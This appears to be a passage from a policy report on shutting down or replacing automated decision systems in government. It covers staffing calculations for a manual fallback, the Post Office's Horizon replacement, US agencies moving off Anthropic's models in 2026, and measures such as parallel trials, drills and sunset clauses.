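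Those eight officials can decide 480 applications a week, so the backlog grows by 720. After four weeks, 2,880 people are waiting, which is six weeks' work. Anyone who applies after that will get a late decision, so the ministry has about a month to find 12 more officials. In some countries the law treats a missed deadline as a refusal or an approval.

A partial shutdown may be enough. If the model wrongly refuses seasonal workers but its approvals are reliable, the ministry can keep the approvals and have officials decide only the cases the model would refuse. If those make up 30% of applications, or 360 a week, six officials can handle them.

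The officials must also know how to decide a case without the model. Allegheny County's call screeners had learned to do this before the county introduced its risk score, but people hired later may never have worked without one. Officials also need evidence in a form they can read. A model may work from coded answers and data sent by the tax office, so the ministry may never have asked applicants for their payslips. If the vendor's software stores the files, the ministry must be able to export them.

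Other software may depend on the output of the system being switched off. If the payment system needs a nightly file of scores, officials have to enter their own decisions in the same format or arrange payments by hand.

### The order of a shutdown

The ministry should start by exporting the records it will need for appeals. It should then set a time after which it will accept no more results from the system, and block any automatic letters, payments or debt collection based on faulty results. Services Australia left out the blocking step when it stopped Robodebt.

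What happens to a case in progress depends on how far it has got.

| Stage of the application | What officials do |
|---|---|
| Received but not scored | Decide it by hand |
| Scored but not decided | Decide it by hand, without looking at the score |
| Decided, but the letter has not gone out | Hold the letter and check the case; they may need a legal power to revise the decision |
| Applicant notified | Leave the decision in force unless they have the power to change it, and include it in any bulk reversal |

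The ministry then tells people who are waiting that an official will decide their application, and when. Where the law allows, it should extend grants that are due for renewal so that people don't lose money because of the shutdown. It should write down early what the model must do before anyone switches it back on, such as passing a test on closed cases. Otherwise managers may respond to a growing backlog by restarting the model with the fault still there.

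### Why governments have cancelled systems

In 2020 the Data Justice Lab, a research group, searched for automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports 61: 33 in North America, 11 in Europe outside Britain, 10 in Britain and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and benefits. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to a cancellation, so most systems appear more than once below.

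| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

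Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans, many of them on facial recognition, that apparently came before the authority had used the technology. Of the other 43 systems, 31 were already in use when the authority stopped them. The 19 cases of legal action include nine that involved city councils passing bans, so not all were lawsuits.

Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking researchers and civil society groups and by searching news reports and official documents, so they were more likely to hear of a cancellation that followed a campaign than of one an agency made quietly. Their count also can't show how often governments cancel systems, because few governments published registers of the systems they were using.

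The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, while still testing the system, and the review contributed to the state's decision not to go ahead with it. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS ran for years despite critical reviews and press coverage.

Only six of the cancellations involved procurement or ownership. That count could understate how often dependence on a vendor causes trouble, because a list of cancelled systems leaves out those that an agency cannot get rid of, such as one that Britain's Post Office has had for years.

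### Britain's attempts to replace Horizon

Post Office branches still use Horizon, the accounting software behind the quashed convictions. It combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and is written in versions of programming languages that are now outdated. The Post Office therefore could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier", according to its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025).

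The Post Office first tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres in Belfast to Amazon's cloud service. It gave up in November 2022 because the software was too old and complex, and the failed plan cost £31 million, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. A successful move would still have left branches using the same software.

The Post Office was also building a replacement, New Branch IT (NBIT), largely in-house. Its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government reviewers rated it "currently unachievable", as Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?* reported. Consultants from Public Digital found too few senior people with experience of such a large project. The Post Office planned to expand the team from 327 to 526 people by March 2025, but its salaries were not competitive. The consultants also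 questioned why it was building a till system from scratch instead of buying one. Equipment it had already bought for branches sat in a warehouse because the software was not ready.

In 2025 the Post Office abandoned its in-house NBIT system and sought outside suppliers under contracts worth £492 million, or apparently £410 million before tax, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. Meanwhile, it had to keep extending Fujitsu's contract.

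| Extension agreed | New end date | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | March 2024 | £42.5 million |
| 2023 (two contracts) | March 2025 | £53.1 million |
| November 2024 | March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | March 2027 | £41 million |

These extensions add up to about £200 million. The contract has grown from an original value of about £847 million to £2.48 billion. The Post Office justified the last two extensions partly on the ground that each cost less than half the original value. It calculated them at 7.4% and 4.8%, even though the contract's total value had nearly tripled.

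Extensions can also replace planning. In July 2024, with the contract due to expire the following March, Dan Walton, who ran Fujitsu's Post Office account, complained that the Post Office was focusing on an extension and had done little to prepare for the contract's end. Fujitsu was still asking it to appoint an exit manager.

The current plan treats running Horizon and replacing it as separate jobs. Accenture will run the existing software day to day and build the back end of the new system, OneView Commerce will supply the tills, and Escher will provide software for setting up new kinds of transaction. All three had signed contracts by August 2026, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Accenture needs more than the code, so the handover includes what the Post Office called "the knowledge, ways of working and key people".

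The Post Office has since agreed dates with Fujitsu for a handover in summer 2027. The latest extension ends in March 2027, so the Post Office will presumably need another. Branches may keep using Horizon well after Fujitsu leaves, because the new system will arrive in phases and the detailed timetable was still unsettled in August.

The Post Office may also be replacing its dependence on one supplier with dependence on another. It has separately given Accenture a contract, without competition, for other computer services connected to Horizon. The Post Office says only Accenture could do that work while keeping the services running safely.

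### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

American agencies replaced a vendor much faster in 2026. On Friday 27 February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months (Fortune, 2026). By the following Monday, the State Department was moving its internal chatbot from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The Treasury and the health department also said they would comply, and NASA and the government's personnel office told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

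The switch was easy partly because of what staff used Claude for. FedScoop found that they used it for tasks such as writing analytical reports, helping with code and summarising documents. Someone who asks for a summary can read it before acting on it, and can give another company's chatbot much the same instructions.

The switch still had drawbacks. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* pointed out that GPT-4.1 was already outdated. OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027, so if the State Department has kept it, the chatbot will need another model less than a year after the first switch. Some users also took longer to leave. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, almost four months after the order, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

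Agencies that had switched couldn't be sure they would be allowed to switch back. A week after the August court ruling in Anthropic's favour, a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk, although the commerce secretary had indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

Replacing a model that decides grant applications would take more work. Two chatbots may both write a usable summary of Marsh's application, but if one scores Marsh at 35 and the other at 52, changing vendors turns a refusal into a grant. The ministry would have to compare the models on past cases, set a new cut-off, and reconsider its corrections, such as the 10 points for seasonal work.

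Caputo proposes that American agencies should have to go through a new legal process when changing a model amounts to amending the rule it applies. Agencies there reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The proposal would stop an agency from changing its policy by changing vendors, but it could also delay the replacement of a faulty model. An agency could limit the harm from that delay by switching the old model off at once and having officials decide cases until the process is complete.

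### Preparing to switch off

It is easiest for a ministry to find out whether it can work without a model before it starts relying on it. In a parallel trial, officials continue to decide every case by hand while the model scores the same cases without affecting the decisions. The ministry can then compare the results, and it still has a working manual process if the model fails. The main drawback is that the trial delays the savings the ministry bought the model for. At 600 hours of casework a week, an eight-week trial delays up to 4,800 hours of savings, or just over three staff-years. A trial also misses faults that appear only at other times of year. For example, a model that mishandles seasonal workers' cases might look fine in a summer trial, when few of them are off work.

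Regular drills keep the manual process usable. If officials decide one day's applications by hand every three months, they handle 960 a year, which takes 480 hours, or about a third of a staff-year. If they don't see the model's scores, the ministry also gets a regular check on the model's accuracy. But an office that can borrow 12 people for a day may not be able to borrow them for six months, so a successful drill doesn't prove that the office could keep up by hand during a long shutdown.

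A sunset clause ends the authority to use a system on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Supporters of the system then have to show that it works, whereas Robodebt's critics spent years trying to get it stopped. Each renewal takes staff time, though, and a vendor facing an uncertain future may charge more or invest less. An end date can also fail to bring about a change. The Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's Horizon contract because no replacement was ready whenever the end date approached. The decision on renewal has to come early enough to allow time to build a replacement. If that takes two years, officials who review the system three months before the deadline can only extend it.

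A second supplier protects an agency against events that neither the agency nor its vendor controls. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable two models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials were preparing to lift the controls by 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). An agency that relied on either model would have needed a substitute for more than two weeks.

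A substitute for a general-purpose chatbot may cost little more than a second account and some testing. When models are used for decisions about people, the agency has to maintain instructions, cut-offs and test results for both models, and retest whenever either changes. If both vendors are American, the same export order might also cover both. A foreign government could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can pay for the machines and staff. A second copy of a large rule-based system such as Horizon would be far more expensive, and most agencies would do better to spend the money on documenting the first one.

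Developing the software in-house removes the vendor's control over repairs. But the agency must then recruit and keep people who understand it, which the Post Office struggled to do with NBIT. Owning the software also doesn't remove legal obstacles such as Australia's aged care rules.

An agency can keep control of the rules that decide people's cases without building the whole system. It can buy ordinary parts such as tills, databases and document storage, and have its own staff write and test the rules. The Post Office is now trying something similar. It is buying its till system, and Escher says its software will let Post Office staff design, test and release new transactions themselves.
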